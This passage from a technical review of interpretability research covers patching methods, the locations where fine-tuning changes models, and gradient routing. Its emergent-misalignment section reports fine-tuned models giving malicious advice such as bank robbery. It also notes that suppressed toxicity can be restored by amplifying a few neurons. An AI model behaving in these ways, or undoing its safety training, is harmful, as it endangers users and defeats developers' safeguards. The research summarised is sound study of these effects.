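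| Model | Time to patch every neuron | Time for the approximation | Shared among the top 1,000 neurons | Shared among the top 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% | 66% |

Sun and colleagues describe the approximation as a way to screen components before exact tests. For neurons, however, they ran exact patching only in a limited set of cases, to measure the approximation's speed and accuracy. They ranked neurons mainly by the approximate scores, which miss about half of the true top 1,000 in the two larger models.

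### What the patches showed about following instructions

On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching gave higher scores to neurons in the early layers. The two sets of high-scoring components overlapped little. The pattern was similar at all three model sizes.

Sun and colleagues then replaced whole groups of top-ranked components and checked the model's answers. These tests depend less on the accuracy of the ranking because they directly measure the effect of ablating or restoring the chosen components. Performance fell sharply when the researchers ablated a few of the heads found by activation patching, but copying those heads' fine-tuned weights into the base model restored little of it. Ablating the early neurons found by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them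 recovered much more. These results fit the chain example, with early neurons producing the signal and middle-layer heads passing it on.

The early neurons also seemed to work as a group. Ablating a fairly small set of them could cause an abrupt collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scores for single components are least reliable in such cases, so the ranking may have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

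To check whether the neurons supplied the heads' input, Sun and colleagues listed, for each of the top 20 heads, the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported the input that head needed. On the capital-letters task in the smallest model, the best-matching list shared 77.5 percent of its neurons with the weight-patching list, and the average over the 20 heads was 51 percent. Averaged over all six tasks, these figures were 54 and 35 percent. The larger models gave similar results.

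These overlaps are far above chance, since 200 neurons are only about 0.1 percent of the total. But the two lists are not independent. The scores in both come from multiplying the same weight changes by slopes of the same measure F, and by the chain rule a neuron's support for a head is one part of its total score. We would therefore expect some overlap even if the heads did not depend on these neurons.

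In a further test, the researchers copied the top 5 percent of heads and neurons into the base models. This recovered a substantial part of the instruction following, and components chosen by weight patching did consistently better than those chosen by activation patching. In the smallest model, 5 percent is about 11,500 neurons, so a "sparse" set still contains many components. The neurons were also partly specific to each task. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 early neurons for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task.

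Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models, taking each component's weights mostly from the model in which it scored highest. When they merged a coding model with an instruction-following model, the result scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for plain averaging. Their method had the best overall average for three of the four combinations. These results show that the scores are useful for merging, but they are weaker evidence about where the behaviour is stored. The instruction-following model scored only 35.5 on its own, so preserving its important parts doesn't fully explain the merged model's score. A better test would have applied the same merging rule to shuffled scores.

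The evidence also covers only six tasks, which Sun and colleagues selected because the directions for the other IFEval tasks were too weak to use. They call the early neurons "candidate" sources because a finer division of the network might trace the signal to smaller units.

### Predicting many ablations at once

If components interact, researchers need to remove them in groups, but the number of possible groups is enormous. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove random groups and use the results to predict the effects of other groups. Their method, component attribution, gives each component a score wᵢ for a particular input and predicts the output as

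output ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components that remain

To find the scores, they ablate a random 5 or 10 percent of the components, record the output, repeat this many thousands of times, and fit the formula by linear regression. They tested it on three image classifiers by comparing predicted and actual outputs for new random ablations:

| Model | Components | Random ablations | Correlation, one-at-a-time scores | Correlation, regression scores |
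|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The one-at-a-time scores come from ablating each component separately. A gradient approximation did even worse, with correlations of 0.24, 0.17 and 0.54. So the effect of removing a component alone poorly predicts what happens when hundreds of others are also missing.

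The regression scores depend on how many components the researcher removes. Suppose either A or B is enough, and each is missing half the time, independently of the other. Both get a score of 0.5, which correctly shows that they matter. But they also get 0.5 when the model needs both, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases. If each component is missing only a tenth of the time, the scores are 0.9 when the model needs both, but 0.1 when either is enough, because A then makes a difference only when B is missing.

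A sum of separate scores cannot represent such interactions exactly. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too simple for a modern network, but justify it by how well it predicts. Its predictions became less accurate when they removed a larger share of the components than in the data used to fit it. For ResNet-50, the correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.48 when the share rose from 5 to 10 percent.

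### Self-repair

Two components can be redundant because both always do the same job, or because the later one changes its output when the earlier one is ablated, which is called self-repair. Suppose component A adds 0.8 to the score of the right answer and component B, in a later layer, adds 0.1. If B adds 0.6 when A is ablated, the score only falls from 0.9 to 0.6, which makes A look much less important than it was.

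Path patching can separate the two effects. If the researcher removes A's direct contribution to the output but holds B at its original activation, the score falls to 0.1. This fall of 0.8 measures A's direct contribution, while the fall of 0.3 measures how much the model loses when B is free to respond to A's removal.

The heads in Singh and colleagues' network were redundant, but they operated in parallel in the last layer, so none could respond to the loss of another. Later components in deeper models have more opportunity to compensate, which makes single ablations harder to interpret.

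### Unnatural activations and the choice of measure

An ablation can also do too much damage. If a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 6, later components may rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero removes that constant as well as any information the small variation carried. Replacing an activation with its average can be just as artificial. A neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 has an average of perhaps 5, a value that later components have never received. Conmy and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues raised this objection to both zero and average values in 2022. Shah and colleagues accept that zeroing a component's weights shifts later activations out of their normal range and does not simply "remove" the component.

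An activation taken from another input is a value the model can produce, but patching it in may create a combination of activations that the model never would. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a value from the clean run may be incompatible with the corrupted context. Weight patching carries a similar risk, since fine-tuned weights may depend on changes elsewhere in the model. Singh and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when the second layer could not readily use a first layer trained from different starting weights. The mismatch should be milder between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

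The measure of behaviour can change the result even when the patch stays the same. Take a model choosing between two tokens, and let the score difference be the right token's score minus the wrong one's. Suppose it is −2 in the base model, 2 in the patched model and 6 in the fine-tuned model:

| Measure | Base | Patched | Fine-tuned | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | −2 | 2 | 6 | 50% |
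| Probability of the right token | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 87% |
| Right token ranked first | No | Yes | Yes | 100% |

A researcher could report from this one patch that the component carries half or all of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues checked their choice of the internal direction by also ranking components by the KL divergence between the models' outputs. For capital letters in the 8-billion-parameter model, the two rankings largely agreed. That is reassuring for that task, though the sizes of the effects could still differ.

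### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Several explanations may pass the test even when the interventions are clean and the measure is sensible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

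They looked for explanations in two ways. In one search, they deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. Circuits did not have to be minimal to count, so some presumably differ only by harmless extra parts. But each circuit also had, on average, about 536 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates.

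In the other search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, they changed an intermediate value, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to the network, all with perfect scores. Both algorithms passed, so the test did not show which one the network used or where.

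The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit search. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but not to one.

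These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The counts also depend on lenient tests, which checked only that a circuit worked by itself on the inputs the researchers supplied, not that the full network relies on it.

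Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving components out, and using several criteria at once. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They also consider accepting more than one explanation, since two incompatible circuits may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. Accepting both is less helpful for a claim about what training did, because the circuits may assign the same behaviour to different weights.

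### Controls and their limits

No single intervention avoids all these problems, but combining several can rule out many errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

Joint ablations guard against redundancy and self-repair. If removing either of two components has no effect but removing both destroys the behaviour, single ablations would miss the pair. It is hard to know which groups to try. The 229,000 neurons of the smallest Llama model form about 26 billion pairs, and testing them all at the speed of Sun and colleagues' exact method would take about 330 years. Testing random groups or using gradients narrows the search, but both approaches can miss a combination that matters only when all its members are present.

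Matched random controls show whether the damage is specific to the chosen components. The researcher ablates or patches the same number of components, picked at random from the same layers and with weight changes of similar size. Sun and colleagues compared their chosen components with random ones. Ablating 2,000 neurons might stop a model from writing in capital letters only because it can no longer write properly, and the researcher couldn't rule this out without such a control. The control can't show that the chosen components are the only ones that would work.

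Researchers can use held-out prompts to test whether a result depends on the examples used to find it. Sun and colleagues used half of their data to find the instruction direction and the other half to study components. Results on new prompts of the same type don't show whether the same components would carry the behaviour with different wording, in a longer conversation or in another language.

When two candidate circuits both fit the results so far, further interventions can distinguish them only if the circuits predict different results. Finding such an experiment is practical in a network with six hidden neurons. In a language model, researchers usually know only the circuit they have found, so they have no rival explanation to help them decide what to test next.

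## Where does fine-tuning put a new behaviour?

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has working circuits, so a new behaviour may not require a new mechanism. Training might strengthen an existing circuit, leave the existing circuits in place and add a small part that redirects them, or build a mechanism that the base model lacked.

These possibilities predict different experimental results. If training strengthened a circuit, researchers should find the same circuit active in the base model. If it added a redirecting part, removing that part should bring the old behaviour back. If it built a new mechanism, the base model should have no counterpart, and removing the mechanism should take away only what fine-tuning added.

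### Strengthening an existing circuit

The best evidence for strengthening comes from entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this ability in Llama-7B, an open model from 2023, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each prompt described seven objects in seven labelled boxes, and the model had to name what one of the boxes contained. One version, Vicuna-7B, was fine-tuned on user conversations. The other two were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B through low-rank adapters and FLoat-7B through ordinary training of its weights. Although the arithmetic data had nothing to do with boxes, training on it raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 percent.

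Using path patching on Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads. They kept all the MLPs, replaced every other head's output with its average, and measured how well the circuit did the task alone. Then they tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models without adjusting the list. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's:

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
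|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so fine-tuning clearly preserved the circuit, but the table is weaker evidence that the circuit explains the improvement. Even if the 72 heads had stayed at 0.66, their faithfulness in the arithmetic models would be 0.80. The circuit gained 7 points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B, while the whole models gained 16. Vicuna-7B provides little evidence either way, because fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy.

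The rest of the gain seems to come from additional heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, including almost all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. In all four models, some heads compute the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position on, and a third group retrieves the object at that position. The researchers confirmed this by copying activations from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first, after which the model named the third object.

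Prakash and colleagues also copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both models read the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads was enough to raise Llama-7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and copying those of the heads that pass on the position gave a substantial part of the gain. Llama-7B could evidently still use the new outputs. But the copied heads came from the larger circuits, so the result doesn't show that the original heads alone could produce the whole improvement. It also doesn't show that training changed the fetching heads themselves, since a head's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

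Arithmetic training therefore enlarged and improved a mechanism that Llama-7B already had. This evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and the base model could already do the task two-thirds of the time.

### A wrapper around an old skill

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) argues that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's capabilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" on top. If the pretrained model computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation.

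Their main experiment made it easy for a small transformer to learn a wrapper. During pretraining, the model learned to count letters in artificial strings, and 99.9 percent of the counting questions were about the letter a. The fine-tuning questions were all about b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

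The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost the ability to count a. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the old ability came back and the new one deteriorated. They chose the neurons whose deletion would most help the old task, so some recovery was expected. But a network that had unlearned counting a could hardly regain the ability by losing so few neurons. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the count of a from the middle layers.

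The researchers then trained the model on its old task again. It regained perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model learning the task from a different starting point. When pretraining had included more questions about b, recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps.

A similar effect appeared in small language models trained on children's stories and then fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. Two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12 percent of their stories, the same rate as a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, these two models reached 44 and 56 percent, while the control reached 31 percent. This quick relearning shows that the weights had not moved far from a setting that produces twists, but it is weaker evidence that fine-tuning had left a twist-writing mechanism intact.

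Jain and colleagues' own results also include exceptions to the wrapper account. They fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, and probes sometimes recovered the old count less well at the higher rate. They also tested models whose counting program they had written into the weights by hand. In these, attention stayed on the old letter unless they both used the higher rate and removed the shortcut from the data. Fine-tuning can therefore change the underlying computation if the steps are large enough and no easy modification of the old skill solves the new task.

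### Preference training and toxicity

Developers often fine-tune models to stop doing something. If fine-tuning only added a part that redirects the model, the unwanted ability would still be there. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters. They trained it with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which reduced its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

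Lee and colleagues identified 128 MLP neurons that write vectors promoting insults and obscenities into the residual stream. DPO barely changed these vectors, but the neurons became less active because earlier layers had slightly shifted the residual stream.

The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons, most of which were inactive on the toxic prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron's activation is usually a small negative number rather than zero, so it still contributes a little. Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and training moves each one's vector by −0.01 along the same direction. Together, these changes add 0.5 in that direction.

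To undo the training, the researchers multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which made these neurons easier to trigger. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model's general prediction quality did not decline. As with Jain and colleagues' counting models, training had bypassed the old behaviour and left it recoverable. But the bypass was spread through the network, whereas the counting models' wrapper was in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for drifting from the original model favours many small changes over a few large ones.

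Later work showed that quietening the toxic neurons is a minor part of what DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, with Lee among them, repeated the experiment on four models. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced:

| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Effect reproduced by the 256 most toxic neurons | Effect reproduced by all neurons that moved away from toxicity |
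|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The last column covers just over half of the MLP neurons in each model. Yang and colleagues sort them into four groups, according to whether a neuron's vector promotes or opposes toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. After DPO, some of these neurons write less toxicity and others write more of its opposite. Figures can exceed 100 percent because the column excludes the other neurons, which moved towards toxicity and partly cancelled the effect.

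DPO redirected existing mechanisms in these models, but the changes that redirected them were spread across the network. They involved half of the neurons, which is too many to call a location in any useful sense.

### New attention heads in reasoning models

Training for mathematical reasoning changes a model's behaviour more than detoxification does, so it is a natural place to look for new mechanisms. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before and after such training and listed the "emergent" heads, which were in the circuit only after training.

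The pattern depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model added many heads to the circuit, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half of them had joined within 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added only a few at a time, and many dropped out as training continued. Their number rose and fell with the model's reward. In a smaller Llama model, supervised fine-tuning added heads in earlier layers, and GRPO eventually added many more heads than it had in Qwen.

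These heads are new to the circuit, but all of them already existed in the base model and had some function there. A head can join a circuit merely because its score rises past the cutoff. The comparison also contrasted typical answer openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for reasoning models and "To determine" for base models. Some of the heads may therefore help produce the style of a reasoning model's opening sentence without contributing to the mathematics.

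Ablation should settle the matter, but the results are mixed. Park and colleagues removed between five and ten heads at a time from two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
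| 1.5 billion parameters | Heads used only by the base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7 billion parameters | Heads used only by the base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score, but removing heads that supposedly belonged only to the base model's circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads improved three of the four scores. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the smaller model's drop on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem.

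Strengthening or weakening heads gave similarly unclear results. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO and rescaled their activations in the base model. Multiplying the activations by 1.3 raised the score on MATH, another set of competition problems, from 56 to 60, but halving them raised it to 63. Because both changes raised the score, it is weak evidence of what the heads contribute. Halving the activations did lower the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3, a drop of three problems out of 30.

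Removing emergent heads had the strongest effect in the models trained by supervised fine-tuning, where removing about ten lowered scores on every test, often to nearly zero. Those models clearly depend on the heads, but the heads may not specialise in reasoning, since removing heads involved in answering trivia questions also reduced the smaller DeepSeek model's scores to zero on every test.

Park and colleagues describe GRPO as mainly reusing existing pathways, which would make it closer to strengthening them than to building new ones. Their evidence supports the claim that reasoning training recruits different heads, but there is much less support for the claim that those heads form a mechanism the base model lacked.

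### Emergent misalignment

In all these cases, the behaviour that changed was at least close to what the training rewarded. But in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

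In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. For example, a model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct answers to the same kinds of question remained aligned.

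Harmful fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment without stripping away a safety wrapper of the sort that Jain and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had no such wrapper to remove. It behaved badly in a few narrow areas but wasn't broadly misaligned at first. Harmful fine-tuning made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

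Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy for a model to reach and probably uses something it has already learned.

### Persona features

To find out what that might be, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a form of the dictionary learning described earlier, on the middle layer of GPT-4o. It gave 2.1 million directions in activation space. They then narrowed these down:

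1. They compared the activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 directions that had increased most.
2. They added each of these to the activations of the original model and checked whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models and checked whether the misalignment decreased.

Ten directions passed. The one with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the model's pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The toxic persona was more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined than in any of the well-behaved ones.

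Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Making such a character more active raises the probability of bad car advice, which lowers the training loss, but it also raises the probability of everything else the character might say.

This is plausible because gradients add up across examples. All 6,000 bad answers consistently reinforce a direction that makes them all more likely, whereas only a few reinforce a change that helps with one kind of engine fault. Saxe and colleagues' shared pathways learned faster than the others for a similar reason. However, this is an analogy with a much simpler network, and the persona experiments did not measure the competing gradients.

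In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model made up to 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) adds evidence that the base model determines how misalignment spreads. A model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in partly similar directions on training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

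Adding a direction to a finished model doesn't show whether training needed it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent.

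This is the strongest causal evidence for the persona account, but the intervention might work by changing assistant behaviour in general. The removed directions overlapped considerably with the direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant character (average cosine similarity 0.565). The answers became more coherent, however, which suggests that the intervention didn't simply damage the model.

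### Three fine-tunes that share attention heads

Finding a direction in activation space does not show which components produce it. Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models develop similar misalignment directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

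For each fine-tuned model, Haseeb and Tahir calculated a misalignment direction, the average difference between the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and measured how far this moved the activations along that direction. Of the 368 heads they ranked in each model, three were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. However, the models are not independent samples, because they share a base model and the rankings used the same prompts and answers.

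The more important test replaced each model's top five heads with their outputs in the base model while it wrote answers:

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| After restoring the top five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| After restoring five random heads from the same layers | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Share of misalignment remaining after restoring the top five | 59% | 25% | 27% |

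The answers remained at least as coherent as before, so misalignment did not fall just because the model was broken. On this test, five heads account for most of the effect in the finance and sports models, but more than half of the effect remained in the medical model. The advantage over random heads was also much smaller in the medical model, at 10.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 20.2).

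Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads' outputs between models and measured how strongly each model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. On average, another model's heads reproduced between 59 and 119 percent of what the model's own heads contributed to this preference. The heads seem to have similar effects in all three models, at least on fixed text.

The paper is a preprint that covers one base model and one random seed per dataset, and its main test used nine prompts with 16 answers each. It also locates the misalignment only in the forward pass, so, as in Sun and colleagues' study of instruction following, the heads may be passing on a signal that training created elsewhere.

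### How stable is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how much there is to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, mostly because of a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models went back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed. The paper also finds little evidence of an internal signature that reliably predicts the onset of misalignment.

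That finding makes one of Wang and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with only 35 steps of training on correct code. Before concluding that the aligned behaviour had survived intact beneath the misaligned persona, one would have to rule out differences in length or format.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that a high rate may partly reflect a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for the broad generalisation as still open. The persona account has more causal support than any rival discussed here, but the size of the effect in any one model is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Comparisons within one study, such as Haseeb and Tahir's between selected and random heads, are safer because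 the same judge scored both.

### Where a behaviour is and where to change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used facts stored in language models to test whether finding the components that carry a behaviour shows which ones to edit. They located each fact by activation patching, one layer at a time, then edited the MLP weights in various layers to replace the fact with a new one. Edits worked no better in the layers where patching had the largest effect than in other layers. The choice of layer predicted success far better than the patching results did.

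The two-weight chain from the previous section shows how this can happen. Weight patching correctly identifies u as the part that learned the behaviour. But fine-tuning left both u and v at 1, so an engineer can restore the original output of 0.1 by setting either weight to 0.1. Which edit is better depends on what else passes through each component, which the localization experiment did not measure.

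A good place to intervene on a behaviour is not always where training changed the model. Lee and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, without any training, by subtracting a single toxic neuron's vector from the last layer. DPO left that vector almost unchanged. Lee and colleagues also restored toxicity after DPO through seven neurons, although DPO had suppressed it through changes spread over thousands of others.

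Yang and colleagues edited activations across the network according to how each neuron's vector related to toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit matched DPO's toxicity score of 0.241 and disturbed the model's predictions less by one measure, but the edited model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less closely than DPO's did. The edit copied the general pattern of DPO's changes, so knowing how the behaviour was distributed helped. Knowing only the most toxic neurons would have helped much less, since these reproduced 3 percent of DPO's effect in that model.

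An edit can also remove the behaviour an engineer is measuring but leave its source in place. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code. Training on correct health advice suppressed its broad misalignment nearly as well as training on correct code did, but the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

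## Can training be confined to chosen components?

Researchers usually have to search a model after training to find which components produce a behaviour. If developers could choose those components in advance, they would know where the behaviour was and could remove it by deleting them.

The simplest way to confine training to chosen components is to freeze all the other weights. Another way is to freeze the whole model and train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to it. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly.

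### What freezing leaves open

Freezing weights determines which weights change, but not what the others learn. An adapter trained on medical answers in Spanish will learn some medicine and some Spanish, because both lower the loss, and deleting the adapter removes both. Training two adapters on the same answers wouldn't separate the medicine from the Spanish, since every answer would update both adapters.

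A component's behavior can change even when its weights are frozen. For example, a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, a − 1), where a comes from an earlier layer, outputs 0 when a = 0.5. If training raises a to 2 for the same input, the neuron outputs 1, although its own weights haven't changed.

*GRIP* (2026) describes this problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router chooses which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token. Even when the router was frozen during unlearning (training a model to lose some knowledge), it began sending tokens to different experts because updates to earlier experts changed its input.

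Freezing a component also leaves the error it would have corrected, and other components can learn to correct it instead. When the first path of the two-path network was frozen, the second learned to supply the missing output. This makes it harder to prevent a behaviour by freezing components, but it can help a developer who wants the behaviour to be learned in a particular component.

### Masking the gradient for each example

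Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, freezes different parts for different examples. It changes the chain rule by adding a weight α to every connection:

∂̃L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Here v is any quantity in the network, the sum covers the quantities u that v feeds directly, and the tilde marks a routed slope. The developer sets the α values separately for each training example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, while setting one to 0 stops the error from flowing back along its connection.

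Masking a layer's gradient takes one extra line of code. The program multiplies the layer's activation by a mask, multiplies a copy of the activation by one minus the mask, and adds the two. It treats the copy as a constant when it computes gradients. The sum equals the original activation, so the forward pass is unchanged, but the gradient reaching the layer is multiplied by the mask.

The position of the mask matters, as the two-path network shows. Suppose we want an example to update only path 2, so we mask the gradient at path 1's hidden activation, u₁·x. The slope of u₁ becomes zero, but v₁ comes after the mask, so its slope is still −0.24. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 raises v₁ from 1.0 to 1.12. As a result, path 1's contribution grows by 0.060, while path 2's grows by only 0.013.

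Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out the same leak in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The original method masks activations, so the weights that take them as input can still change. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. In the two-path network, this would stop both u₁ and v₁ from changing.

### Choosing where a concept goes

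Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They used images of handwritten digits and a code of 32 numbers. Training on digits 0 to 4 updated only the half of the encoder that produced the first 16 numbers, and training on digits 5 to 9 updated only the other half. A penalty on large code values encouraged each half to specialise.

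To check the split, the researchers trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half of the code. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Leaving 0 to 4 out of the training data would not have been enough. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits still produced codes from which a decoder could rebuild the other five fairly accurately.

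In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues tried to put one concept into a single dimension of the residual stream. Wherever the next token was "California", they masked the gradient from layer 6 to layer 18 in all dimensions except that one. After training, "California" was the token whose output vector aligned most closely with that dimension. Tokens whose gradients they had not masked, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also ranked near the top. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

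This shows that the dimension is enough to bring up the topic. Finding out whether the rest of the network had also learned about California would require removing the dimension and testing what remained.

### Expanding, routing and ablating

Cloud and colleagues made a stronger test by removing a whole topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The topic to forget was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. Their procedure has three steps:

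1. Expand the model by adding neurons to certain layers.
2. Train it from scratch, routing selected tokens in the forest stories to the new neurons.
3. Ablate the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on the other stories to repair any general damage.

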